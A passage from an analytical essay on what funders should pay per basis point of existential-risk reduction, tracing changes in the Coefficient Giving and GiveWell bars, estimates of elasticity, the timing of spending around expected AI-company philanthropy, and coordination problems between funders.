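| What should the movement pay? | $25–50 million | Stein-Perlman, 2021 | Judgement, corrected by the reversal test |
| | $100 million, or $300 million if urgent | Zhang, 2021 | Worked back from a project that had become acceptable |
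| | $154 million | Skade, 2021 | Guessed the effect of losing $2 billion |
| | $1 billion | Habryka, 2021 | Gut estimate |
| | $100 million (strict), $500 million (median) | Rethink Priorities, 2022 | Working bars for screening projects |
| | At least $5.4 million | Sempere, published 2026 | All funds divided by all risk |
| What does the work cost? | $7–27 million | Sempere, published 2026 | AI safety field's cost divided by its effect |
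| | $34–340 million | Kiely, 2021 | Converted a guess about one fund's grants |
| | $120 million | *Introducing Impact List*, 2026 | Language models' synthesis of research |
| | $260 million | Rethink Priorities, 2022 | Model of trials of emergency foods |
| | $20 billion | Cotra on 80,000 Hours, 2021 | Cautious model of faster vaccines |
| What could humanity mobilise? | $3 billion | Sempere, published 2026 | Wages of a vast project divided by all risk |
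| When do malaria charities save present lives as cheaply? | $3.5 billion | A reader, 2021 | Present lives times $5,000 |
| What is it worth? | $65–340 billion, to Americans | Shulman and Thornley; Jones | Present lives at government prices |
| | $70 billion to $100 trillion | Sempere, 2021 | Discounted value of the future |

A funder choosing among existential risk projects should compare each project's cost per basis point with the funder's own bar. If it can still buy basis points at $100 million each but uses the $3.5 billion figure as its bar, it will accept projects that cost up to 35 times as much as it needs to pay. With Cotra's $20 billion, that rises to 200 times.

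To choose between causes, a funder needs to value a basis point in terms of what the other cause achieves. Suppose a donor counts only present lives, and bednets save one for $5,000. Risk reduction is then the better choice at any price below $4 billion per basis point. If the donor refused to pay more than $100 million per basis point, they would reject a project that costs $300 million per basis point and fund bednets instead. That project would save present lives at an expected $375 each, so the donor would save less than a tenth as many lives by funding bednets.

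For a researcher deciding whether to study a project that is too expensive today, the relevant price is the bar funders will have when the project is ready. Suppose a project would remove 10 basis points of risk for $3 billion, the current bar is $100 million per basis point, and there is a 30% chance that the bar will rise to $500 million. At the higher bar, $3 billion spent elsewhere would buy only six basis points, so the project would gain four. If a $2 million study adds 10 percentage points to the chance that the project will be ready, its expected value is 0.3 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.12 basis points. The study therefore costs about $17 million per basis point, which is well below even the current bar.

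Today's bar would have ruled that study out. The opposite mistake is to study everything that costs less than it is worth, including projects that nobody could ever afford. Zhang made an exception for plans so large and clear that other billionaires or governments might pay for them. For example, Zhang thought a guaranteed solution to AI risk costing $100 trillion would be worth researching, even though the movement could never afford it.

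Individual donors should use the marginal price. At $100 million per basis point, a gift of $10,000 would be expected to save 80 people alive today. At Sempere's $5.4 million, it would be expected to save almost 1,500. In a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a writer for 80,000 Hours guesses that marginal returns are 10 to 100 times lower than returns on the first $1 billion, because the world is likely to spend tens or hundreds of billions on existential risk over the coming decades. On that view, someone who cares only about present people could reasonably prefer malaria charities.

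The same distinction applies to careers. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* supposes that 350 people in the field have together lowered existential risk by 10 percentage points. The average is 286 microdooms per person, but the effect of one more person could be much smaller. Suppose the total reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce and reaches 20 percentage points at 100,000 people. An extra person in a workforce of n then removes

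0.20 / (n × ln 100,000)

which is about 49 microdooms when n is 350. With the 1,400 people that Abramovitch counted more recently, it would be about 12. The post also tries a straight line, on which growing from 350 people to 10,000 removes another 10 percentage points, and gets 10 microdooms per career. A student who used the average would therefore overstate the effect of joining by a factor of six on the logarithmic model and almost thirty on the straight line. All these figures assume that the field has been, or could be, remarkably successful.

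The post adds that averting a microdoom saves 8,000 present lives, which at $5,000 each comes to $40 million. At a bar of $100 million per basis point (100 microdooms), an employer can pay at most $1 million, not $40 million, for each microdoom that a new researcher averts.

A government deciding whether to act should ask what the reduction is worth to its citizens. An official who used a foundation's $100 million bar or Sempere's $3 billion ceiling would wrongly reject Shulman and Thornley's package at $40 billion per basis point. The writer for 80,000 Hours calculates that a one-percentage-point reduction would pass a government cost-benefit test at any price up to $16.5 trillion, or $165 billion per basis point.

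Campaigners can also ask a government for too much by presenting a value that includes every future generation. Shulman and Thornley argue that such a value would justify policies too extreme for voters to accept. Relying on it would give officials a reason to dismiss projects that the benefit to present voters alone could justify.

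## What happened to funders' bars when their budgets changed?

The best record of a funder moving its bar concerns years of healthy life, not existential risk. Coefficient Giving has explained most changes to the bar for its global health and wellbeing grants, including those it made as Open Philanthropy. The bar is a multiple of the good done by giving a dollar to someone on $50,000 a year, so the value of a healthy year divided by the bar is the most it will pay for one:

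| Date | Bar | Value of a healthy year | Accepted price | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 100x | $50,000 | $500 | Cash transfers could absorb almost any sum |
| 2019 | about 1,000x | $50,000 | $50 | Better projects |
| November 2021 | about 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 | New health weights, more money |
| July 2022 | 1,100x to 1,200x | $100,000 | $83 to $91 | Assets down 40% |
| 2023 | just over 2,000x | $100,000 | just under $50 | Assets down, money moved to other causes, better projects |
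| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $100,000 | $50 | Assets up 50%, offset by better projects |
| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $100,000 | $100 | More money expected |

Only some of these changes came from the budget.

### The tenfold change of 2019

Open Philanthropy originally required a grant to do at least as much good as giving the same amount in cash through GiveDirectly, whose recipients consumed about a hundredth as much as the average American. If doubling anyone's income does that person the same amount of good, a dollar is worth about 100 times as much to a recipient as to the average American. A grant therefore had to do at least 100 times as much good as giving the same amount to average Americans.

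Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* explains why matching cash transfers was no longer a strict enough bar. In 2015, GiveWell had three charities that it thought were 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash, with short-term room for about $145 million. By the end of 2018, it had seven that it thought were 5 to 15 times as cost-effective, with room for $290 million. A project that only matched cash was a poor use of money that could go to one of those charities instead. The bar rose tenfold because the returns curve had shifted, and the budget had little effect.

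The new standard would have excluded most of the earlier work on American policy and scientific research. Staff had made rough estimates for 33 of the largest grants, totalling $73 million. All 33 reached 100x, but only eight, totalling about $32 million, reached 1,000x. Open Philanthropy suspected that the estimates were too high, since the people who made them already wanted to fund the grants. It didn't close the programmes, partly because one or two great successes could make up for the rest.

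### A change of units in 2021

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy again announced a bar of roughly 1,000x, but it had doubled the value it assigned to a healthy year of life from $50,000 to $100,000.

Open Philanthropy derived both values from how it measures the benefit of income. If that benefit is logarithmic, an extra dollar for someone on $50,000 adds 1/50,000 of a unit of benefit, so a whole unit is worth $50,000. Open Philanthropy had valued a healthy year of life at one unit, or $50,000, and now raised that to two units, or $100,000. It based the change partly on a survey of poor families in Kenya and Ghana, whose answers implied that an extra year of life is worth 2.1 to 3.8 units. Coefficient Giving still uses the $100,000 figure.

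At face value, the accepted price of a healthy year doubled from $50 to $100. Most of that was accounting. Berger put the real loosening at about 20% for GiveWell's charities, which means that the old standard would have been about 1,250x in the new units, or $80 per healthy year. (If every benefit had doubled in value, the old standard would have become 2,000x, and the price would have stayed at $50. It came to only about 1,250x because income gains kept their old value, and because Open Philanthropy also began to count fewer healthy years for each child saved.)

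The loosening from $80 to $100 did reflect an increase in available money, since Open Philanthropy's assets had grown and it expected other donors to give more. It raised its grant to GiveWell's charities from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021, and tentatively planned $500 million for each of the next two years.

### Less money, and two increases in the bar

By July 2022, a fall in the stock market had cut Open Philanthropy's assets by about 40% since the end of 2021. Berger and Favaloro set the bar at 1,100x to 1,200x and cut that year's planned funding for GiveWell's recommended charities from $500 million to $350 million. The most the funder would pay for a year of healthy life fell by only 9% to 17%.

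The published bar mostly reflects an assumption about returns, so using it as evidence of a flat returns curve would be circular. Berger and Favaloro couldn't list every grant that Open Philanthropy might make over the next 50 years, so they set the bar with a model that assumed constant elasticity. At η = 0.375, the value that Open Philanthropy had used for GiveWell's charities, losing 40% of the money would raise a 1,000x bar to about 1,210x, which is close to the published bar.

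The second increase, in 2023, was much larger and took Open Philanthropy's bar to just over 2,000x. Berger and Oehlsen give three reasons for it. Assets were about a third lower than at the end of 2021. The organisation had decided to spend less on health and wellbeing than it had expected, partly because it was finding more to fund in work on global catastrophic risks. Its newer programmes had also found better grants.

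The loss of assets can't have been the main cause of this second increase. Assets were 40% below their peak when Open Philanthropy set its bar in July 2022, and only a third below when the bar nearly doubled in 2023, although they had fallen further in between. Unless the 2022 bar was far too low, the other two causes must have caused most of the increase.

Much of the cut was to GiveWell's charities, whose share fell from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year for the next three years. Berger and Favaloro had predicted that kind of response, because many of GiveWell's possible grants are about equally cost-effective and lie close to the bar. If the bar rises from 950x to 1,050x, a funder may drop many bednet projects, while research grants at 400x or 3,000x are unaffected.

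The bar was also not a strict cutoff in practice. Open Philanthropy had already promised its programme staff about 75% of the money it expected to spend in 2024 on health and wellbeing outside GiveWell. The bar mainly affected decisions about new programmes, and Berger and Oehlsen expected some individual grants to fall below it.

### More money, and at first almost no change

Good Ventures, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, provides most of Coefficient Giving's money. Its assets grew by roughly 50% between the end of 2023 and December 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Meanwhile, the bar fell only from about 2,100x to 2,000x, so the price of a healthy year rose from $48 to $50.

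If the budget grew in line with the assets, the price would rise by 16% with η = 0.375 and by nearly 50% on a logarithmic curve. Coefficient Giving attributes the smaller rise of 5% to the better grants it had found, for example in reducing lead exposure and promoting economic growth. For these grants to account for the difference, the number of projects available at any given price would have to grow by about a third with η = 0.375, or by a little over 40% on a steep logarithmic curve. That is a lot of new projects for two years, but Coefficient Giving had been searching for them since 2019.

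Seven months later, Coefficient Giving halved the bar to 1,000x and raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It expected much more money from Good Ventures and others, and chose to spend some of it early. It didn't report a matching increase in the money it already had.

*Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) quotes an example from Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving that shows how the bar affects a single grant. The grant would aim to repeal the Jones Act, a century-old American law that restricts shipping between US ports. At a bar of 1,000x, Coefficient Giving would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of having the law repealed ten years early. At the bar it used in December 2025, it would have paid only $850,000 for the same chance.

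On 30 November 2026, it promised another $3.5 billion for 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, accepts that more money lowers the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's marginal grants.

All of these bars depend on how generously staff estimate the good that a grant will do. In 2025, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell each assessed a sample of the other's grants. They agreed closely about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own were roughly three times as high as GiveWell's. A similar exercise in 2022 found a gap of only 27%. The threefold gap is larger than any change in the bar since 2019. A grant that Coefficient Giving makes and rates at 2,000x could fall below 1,000x if GiveWell assessed it.

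### GiveWell's threshold in 2026

GiveWell sets its threshold at a level where it expects to have enough money to fund every opportunity it finds above that level. In November 2025 the threshold was 8 times GiveWell's benchmark, which is based on cash transfers to very poor people. By July 2026 GiveWell had lowered the threshold to 6 times the benchmark. At Coefficient Giving's conversion rate, this raised the most GiveWell would pay for a healthy year from about $56 to $75.

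Over the same period, GiveWell's grants grew much faster. It committed $418 million in 2025 and had passed $400 million by the middle of 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). By the autumn, GiveWell expected to exceed $1 billion for the year.

These figures give an elasticity directly. The accepted price rose by a factor of 8/6 = 1.33 while the budget rose by a factor of 1,000/418 = 2.39, so

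η = ln 1.33 / ln 2.39 ≈ 0.33

This is close to the 0.375 that Open Philanthropy assumed in 2021, but it doesn't confirm that assumption, because GiveWell was not choosing from the same projects in both years. Its research team had grown from 38 people to 79 in two years and was looking for larger grants. Cuts to foreign aid had also left good programmes without money. About $50 million of GiveWell's grants in the first half of 2026 went directly to urgent gaps left by the cuts, which also affected many of its other programmes.

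GiveWell attributes only about $90 million of the year's grants to the lower threshold. That is around 15% of the increase in spending, so most of the new spending would have passed at 8x. If the lower threshold added only $90 million, then a 33% higher price corresponds to a budget only about 22% larger than in 2025, and η is about 1.5. This estimate is probably too high, because the new threshold didn't apply for the whole year.

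A third estimate uses data from only one year. GiveWell reports that its grants in 2025 averaged 16x, against a threshold of 8x, so it paid about half as much for an average unit of good as it was willing to pay for the last one. On a curve with constant elasticity, the average price is (1 − η) times the marginal price, which gives η = 0.5. The growth of the research team doesn't distort this estimate, but the estimate holds only if the curve has the same shape from the first dollar.

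Coefficient Giving's changes can be treated in the same way:

| Comparison | Change in money | Change in accepted price | Implied η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, late 2021 to 2023 | −33% | −52% | 1.8 |
| Coefficient Giving, 2023 to 2025 | +50% | +5% | 0.1 |
| GiveWell, 2025 to 2026, all grants | +139% | +33% | 0.33 |
| GiveWell, 2026, effect of the threshold alone | +22% | +33% | 1.5 |
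| GiveWell, 2025, average against threshold | none | none | 0.5 |

The first estimate is so high and the second so low because both organisations kept finding better projects, which lowers the price at any budget. When money is shrinking, new projects and the smaller budget both push the price down, so attributing the whole fall to the budget overestimates η. When money is growing, new projects offset part of the price increase, so the same calculation underestimates η. For Coefficient Giving, the true figure probably lies somewhere between 0.1 and 1.8, a range too wide to be much help. The 0.5 from GiveWell's grants in a single year is the most useful of the five estimates, but it applies to health programmes.

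### How much money could GiveWell use?

Forecasts of GiveWell's capacity have been both too high and too low. In 2021, GiveWell aimed to direct $1 billion in 2025. It gave up that goal when it learned that Open Philanthropy would probably give less, and it granted less than $500 million in 2025.

In March 2026, GiveWell planned to grant at least $500 million during the year. That figure reflected how much money it expected to have, but many people who follow its work assumed it could find good projects for only about $500 million to $600 million, and some concluded that other donors should look elsewhere. GiveWell's forecast roughly doubled once Coefficient Giving had promised $1 billion.

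GiveWell's largest grant ever suggests that at least one part of the curve is flat. GiveWell is spending $276 million on malaria nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it estimates will avert about 67,000 deaths. That is roughly $4,100 per death, no more than the $5,000 or so that people usually quote for the best charities. GiveWell already assumes in its estimate that half of the 92 million nets would have reached people anyway.

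But the nets are for 2027 to 2029, and GiveWell counts a multi-year grant in the year when it commits the money, so the billion dollars of grants includes nets that have not yet been delivered. Reid reports that by the end of November 2026, Coefficient Giving had paid for about $373 million of grants that GiveWell recommended, out of the $1 billion set aside for the year. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) also shows that GiveWell raised $616 million that year and directed $427 million. (The $427 million is slightly higher than $418 million because it includes gifts that donors restricted to particular charities.) Some of the gap is deliberate, since GiveWell likes to start each year with enough money for that year's grants.

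So a donor who doubts that GiveWell can spend $1 billion well has not yet been proved right or wrong. Still, anyone who estimates a field's capacity from its past spending should check whether a lack of money kept that spending down.

### The record for existential risk

None of the multiples above apply to existential risk. Open Philanthropy divided its money between broad areas of work and judged grants within each. It never tried to rank malaria nets and the prevention of extinction on a single scale. Up to 2022, about 30% of its money went to what it called longtermist areas, which include AI risk and biosecurity, and the rest went to health and wellbeing.

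In *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, Berger says that longtermist spending had been limited more by the number of good projects than by money. If that is right, a moderate gain or loss of assets would have changed little. By 2022 these areas had matured enough to use more money, just as the organisation's assets lost almost half their value. From then on, spending on existential risk more clearly left less money for other causes.

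A second large source of funding, the Future Fund, disappeared in the same year. It also paid for work on the long-term future, and it relied on the wealth of people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, many grantees were left short of money, and Open Philanthropy opened a programme they could apply to.

When one funder is lost, the others should lower the maximum price they accept, even if their own budgets stay the same, because good projects that the lost funder would have paid for become available again. In the logarithmic example, the marginal price is $1 billion plus total spending, divided by 20. Two funders with $4 billion each face a price of $450 million per basis point. If one disappears, the price falls to $250 million. If the survivor also loses half of its money, the price falls to $150 million, a third of the original. A project at $300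 million per basis point that was worth funding before these losses should then be turned down.

Open Philanthropy became stricter about longtermist grants after the collapse, but Berger's review of the year gives no figure for the change. The only cost-effectiveness bar it mentions adjusting is the one for health and wellbeing.

The bars for health and existential risk may not have moved together. Open Philanthropy made its health bar stricter in 2023 partly because it planned to shift money towards catastrophic risks. Such a shift lowers the price a funder will pay for a healthy year and raises the price it will pay for a basis point of existential risk reduction. If a funder loses a third of its assets and raises the share for existential risk from 30% to 45%, its budget for existential risk stays the same, while its budget for health falls by almost half. The price it will pay for a healthy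 year could then drop sharply without any change in what it will pay for a basis point.

This matters for the prices proposed before the collapse, such as Zhang's $100 million per basis point. If the money available for existential risk had then halved and nothing else had changed, that bar would have fallen to between $50 million and $71 million, assuming an η between 0.5 and 1. The money has since grown again, and so has the number of people and organisations that can use it. A bar from 2021 could now be too low or too high, and a funder can't tell which from the health multiples.

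Coefficient Giving's two most recent bars are no better a guide to what it will pay to reduce existential risk. When it lowered its bar from 2,000x to 1,000x in July 2026, it also said it was rapidly expanding its work on transformative AI, but the announcement gives a bar only for health and wellbeing.

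## How should money expected later, or held by others, change the bar today?

A funder can spend its money this year or keep it, so it partly chooses its budget for each year. It can make that choice the way it chooses between projects, by putting each dollar where it removes the most risk.

Suppose work on existential risk falls into two periods, now and later, each with its own projects and the logarithmic returns used earlier (b = $1 billion and k = 20 basis points). A funder that plans to spend $1 billion now and $9 billion later will pay up to $100 million per basis point now and up to $500 million later. The first dollar it brings forward therefore removes five times as much risk as it would have later. If the funder instead spends $5 billion in each period, its bar is $300 million per basis point in both, and the total reduction rises from 59.9 basis points to 71.7 for the same $10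 billion.

Saving also has a return and a danger. Invested money grows by some fraction g between the periods, and there is some chance q that it arrives too late, because the catastrophe has already happened or the danger has passed. The funder should then aim for

price now = price later / ((1 + g) × (1 − q))

If saved money grows by 30% and has a 30% chance of coming too late, the funder should pay about 10% more per basis point now than it expects to pay later. If the chance is 10%, it should pay about 15% less. The examples below set both the growth (g) and the chance of coming too late (q) to zero.

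### When the later money may not come

Now suppose that the funder has only $2 billion. In the later period, other donors will bring either $8 billion or nothing, with equal probability. If the funder spends s billion dollars now and the rest later, the expected reduction is

20 × [ln(1 + s) + ½ ln(3 − s) + ½ ln(11 − s)]

This is largest when one more dollar spent now removes as much risk as one more dollar saved would remove on average:

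1/(1 + s) = ½ × 1/(3 − s) + ½ × 1/(11 − s)

The solution is s = 5 − √12, or about $1.54 billion. The funder should spend $1 billion now if it knew that no outside money was coming, and everything if it knew that the $8 billion was coming.

| Spent now | Basis points removed if nothing comes | If $8 billion comes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 27.7 | 59.9 | 43.8 |
| $1.54 billion | 26.2 | 63.6 | 44.9 |
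| $2 billion | 22.0 | 65.9 | 43.9 |

With $1.54 billion spent now, the bar today is $127 million per basis point. The later price will be $73 million without the outside money and $473 million with it. This bar comes from averaging the risk that a dollar removes in each case, and a dollar removes far more without the outside money. Averaging the two prices instead gives $273 million. A funder that aimed for that price would wrongly spend everything now, because even spending the full $2 billion raises today's price only to $150 million.

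For the same reason, the size of the possible windfall matters much less than its probability. If the outsiders have a 50% chance of bringing $16 billion instead of $8 billion, the best amount to spend now rises only from $1.54 billion to $1.60 billion. At that probability, it never exceeds $1.67 billion, however large the windfall. But if the chance of the $8 billion rises from 50% to 75%, the funder should spend everything now.

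The $460 million or so that the funder does keep is mainly insurance. Each of those dollars removes about six and a half times as much risk if the outside money fails to appear, so the funder should hold the reserve in assets that keep their value in that case. (If the events that bring the money also make catastrophe more likely, the case for this is weaker.)

### The expected wave of AI money

Funders were in a similar position at the end of 2026. Anthropic had sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading and had fallen to $87.64 two trading days later. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of giving that depend on that price:

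- The company has put shares worth about $74 billion into a Public Benefit Fund, but hasn't said when the fund will pay anything out.
- Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in shares, and the company's promise to match their gifts could add roughly $53 billion.
- The founders' $112 billion pledge covers 80% of their shares, but the prospectus calls it voluntary and revocable.

The first two came to about $156 billion on the first day and about $144 billion by 23 November. Most shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders may have to wait a year.

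The founders' pledge shows how quickly such expectations can change, even though the promised share of their wealth stayed at 80%. At the company's February valuation, the pledge would have been worth about $38 billion, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* In October, it would have been worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026).

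OpenAI was supposed to be the other large source. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate, from when both companies were expected to list in 2026, that their listings would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. OpenAI has since moved its listing to the first half of 2027. It is also seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from at least $1.4 trillion in September, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

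Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats the future money for its health work as the product of three uncertain numbers: the value of the assets, the share that owners give away soon, and the share of those gifts that goes to health. The same method works for existential risk. At the price on 23 November, the three Anthropic sources were worth about $260 billion in total. If the owners give away 10% a year and a tenth of that goes to existential risk, the field gains $2.6 billion a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI grants in 2026. If they give away 2% a year and a twentieth of that goes to the field, it gains $260 million a year. Both pairs of guesses are illustrations, but nobody has much better ones. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith he had "basically no idea" how large his organisation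 might become.

Not every project will benefit from this outside money. According to Transformer, groups campaigning to pause AI development are unlikely to receive much from Anthropic's shareholders. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, doesn't accept money from AI companies or their executives. A donor who mainly supports such work should set the bar as if little of the outside money were coming.

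### Spending before the money arrives

Coefficient Giving described its $1 billion commitment to GiveWell's recommendations in July 2026 as a one-off surge and gave several reasons for it. It wanted to smooth spending over time, because it expected good health grants to cost more per unit of good once other donors arrived. It also wanted to give charities time to hire and expand. It thought that if the world handles AI safely, AI could make everyone so much richer that later health grants would be less needed. Good Ventures, its main funder, has also long preferred to spend faster.

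The first reason comes from applying the two-period example to health. By September, Coefficient Giving thought the future money was as likely to be much larger than it expected as to be low or zero. In the example, the funder should spend all $2 billion now if others are certain to bring $8 billion, but only $1.6 billion if they are equally likely to bring nothing or $16 billion. So uncertainty is a reason to keep a reserve even when the upside and downside are equally likely. The reserve doesn't have to be large, though, and guessing wrong does only modest harm. A funder that spends $1.54 billion now and then receives nothing removes 26.2 basis points of risk, compared with 27.7 if it had known nothing was coming.

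The second reason concerns spending that changes the later returns curve. Suppose $100 million spent now on training people and starting organisations would raise k in the later period from 20 to 21. If the $8 billion arrives, this removes an extra 2.2 basis points of risk, at $44 million per basis point. If nothing arrives, it removes only 0.4 basis points, at about $260 million per basis point. On average it costs $76 million per basis point, well below the funder's bar of $127 million. But the value of this kind of grant depends largely on the windfall arriving, whereas a project that reduces risk directly works either way.

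That bet failed in 2022. Some people had left their jobs to start AI safety organisations because the Future Fund had so much to give, and after it collapsed they had to compete for roughly as much money as there had been before the fund. The new shares are tied to a company with real revenue, and Jeff Kaufman, the director of a pathogen-detection project, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned shares if the price crashed. But WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) notes growing concern about a bubble in AI shares, and in an Associated Press story carried by KSL, a historian of philanthropy says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

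The same crash could hurt existing funders. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Good Ventures, were early investors in Anthropic and have moved their stake into a non-profit. If that stake is part of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend, its budget would shrink just when new donors failed to appear.

Kaufman had already made the case for individual donors in December 2025. In his example, a donor has $200,000 for a charity that will get $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. If the donor gives it all now, the charity has $1.2 million this year and $10 million next year. If the donor splits it evenly, the charity has $1.1 million this year and $10.1 million next year. The second $100,000 therefore raises the charity's budget by 9% if given this year, or by 1% if given next year. If returns depend only on percentage increases, as they roughly do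 on the logarithmic curve at large budgets, it does almost nine times as much good this year as next.

His conclusion holds even for someone who doubts that the $10 million will come. If other donors would give $1 million again next year without it, giving everything now is still the better choice as long as the chance of the $10 million is above about 10%. The foundation in the earlier example needed a 75% chance before it should spend everything, because its own spending, unlike the small donor's, changes today's price substantially.

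Some opportunities also expire. Before the American midterm elections of 2026, *we need unhobbled donors* argued that a dollar in 2026 could buy things that a dollar in 2028 couldn't, because politicians were still forming their positions on AI. If so, the returns curve for political work is lower in the later period, which is another reason to spend early. But this applies only to work that depends on the timing, and those elections are now over.

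### Models with more than two periods

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model a single funder who controls all the money for reducing risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on gaining influence over how companies develop AI, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance that AGI turns out well rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Cook and Corlouer average that chance over the dates when AGI might arrive and find the spending schedule that maximizes the average.

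They concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital each year, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%. The 35% figure was for a world in which AGI would probably arrive by 2030 and making it safe was hard. With a median arrival date of 2040 and medium difficulty, the figure was about 12%. The gain over spending only the investment returns was usually 5% to 15%. In an earlier model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate didn't exceed 5% a year even if AGI was coming soon.

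On the logarithmic curve in the two-period example, the first dollar always removes the most risk, so a funder should spend something in every period. On the S-shaped curve, a small budget may achieve almost nothing, so a poor funder may do better to save until it can reach the steep part of the curve. Cook and Corlouer found that a funder with ten times the standard $4 billion should spend its capital at a much higher rate than one with a tenth of the standard amount.

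Their percentages are now out of date. They expected the money for AI safety to grow at 20% a year, slowing to 8.5% over a decade, and they named the FTX Foundation, which ran the Future Fund, as one of the main funders. It collapsed the following month. One reviewer thought the model contained mistakes serious enough to make its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent after a last-minute warning seemed to depend on the units the user entered it in. Cook replied that the main results assumed no such spending. The model's earliest median date, 2030, is only about four years away, which leaves much less time to spread the spending over.

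More recent models address how AI developers, rather than donors, should time their safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a developer that devotes a constant share of its computing power to safety instead of customers can lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. Doing more of the safety work early lowers it much further, because customers lose little when computing power is diverted at that stage and the results protect almost the whole dangerous period.

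*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds a reason to wait: stronger AI models can make safety research more productive, while early results may not apply to later models. In one of its examples, pausing development for a year to do safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if the pause starts when AI can automate coding, and no later start does better. A donor can weigh the same considerations but can't use the percentages, because a donor can't pause development or reassign a company's computers.

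Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* questions whether a donor should concentrate on the possibility that AGI arrives soon. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most valuable if AGI arrives soon. Building up AI safety research in China is more valuable if AGI arrives later, but it will take so long that somebody may have to start now. So a donor has to weigh the probability of each date against how much difference the money could make by then. A high chance of AGI by 2030 raises q, the chance that saved money comes too late, but it doesn't make every project more effective today.

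All of this assumes that one funder controls the money or that all funders agree. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies funders who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders spend all their money early, knowing that the patient ones, who spend nothing at first, will pay for the later work. Each funder's best bar therefore depends on what it expects the others to do.

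### When two funders have different bars

Unequal bars waste money between funders, just as they do between years. Suppose one funder has $1 billion for risks from pandemics, another has $9 billion for risks from AI, and both face the same logarithmic curve. Their bars are $100 million and $500 million per basis point. If the richer funder gave the other $4 billion, both bars would be $300 million, and together the funders would remove 71.7 basis points of risk instead of 59.9. The funders don't need to merge, because the gain comes entirely from moving the money.

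Coefficient Giving gave this as its most important reason for directing so much of its surge to GiveWell. To compare its bar with GiveWell's, Coefficient Giving judged in December 2025 that 9x in GiveWell's units equaled roughly 2,000x in its own.

The most difficult part was allowing for the threefold gap between the two organisations' estimates for Coefficient Giving's own grants. For GiveWell's grants, Coefficient Giving's estimates were only 1.11 times GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving gave equal weight to each organisation's researchers and settled on a correction of 1.6, up from 1.18. Both corrections match the harmonic mean of the disagreements found at the time. An ordinary average of 1.11 and 3 would have given about 2.1. Coefficient Giving also puts 25% more weight on health relative to income than GiveWell does, and had raised its estimate of health's share of the good done by GiveWell's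 grants from 50% to 77%.

Together, these changes raised the estimated value of GiveWell's grants by 44%. Under the old conversion, 9x would have converted to only about 1,400x, so the last grants that GiveWell could fund would have been well below Coefficient Giving's bar.

The uncertainty is large enough to change which funder looks stricter. At the new conversion rate, Coefficient Giving's latest bar of 1,000x is about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, which is looser than GiveWell's 6x. If Coefficient Giving's researchers are right about the grants on which the two disagree, the correction should be 1.11. Its bar is then about 6.5x, slightly stricter than GiveWell's, and it has no reason to move more money. If GiveWell's researchers are right, the correction should be 3, Coefficient Giving's bar is about 2.4x, and it should move much more money.

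Funders of work on existential risk would find this comparison harder still. Suppose two of them each have a bar of $100 million per basis point, but one funder's staff estimate three times as much risk reduction from the same grant. By the other funder's estimates, the first is paying up to $300 million per basis point. If those lower estimates are right, moving money from the first funder to the second would do more good, even though their bars look equal.

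### Waiting for someone else to pay

Funders can also waste money when they agree about the best project. In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Sempere mentions that funders who use one another as a benchmark can end up in a game of chicken, each waiting for the other to give way.

Suppose projects A, B and C cost $100 million each, and two funders have $100 million each. Funder 1 ranks them A, B, C and thinks they would remove 10, 6 and 2 basis points of risk. Funder 2 ranks them A, C, B and thinks that C would remove 6 basis points and B only 2. Both want somebody to pay for A. But whoever pays for it has nothing left for a second choice, while the other funder gets A for free and pays for its own favourite as well. The table gives the total reduction as Funder 1 and then Funder 2 would estimate it:

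| | Funder 2 pays for A | Funder 2 pays for C |
|---|---|---|
| Funder 1 pays for A | 10 and 10 | 12 and 16 |
| Funder 1 pays for B | 16 and 12 | 8 and 8 |

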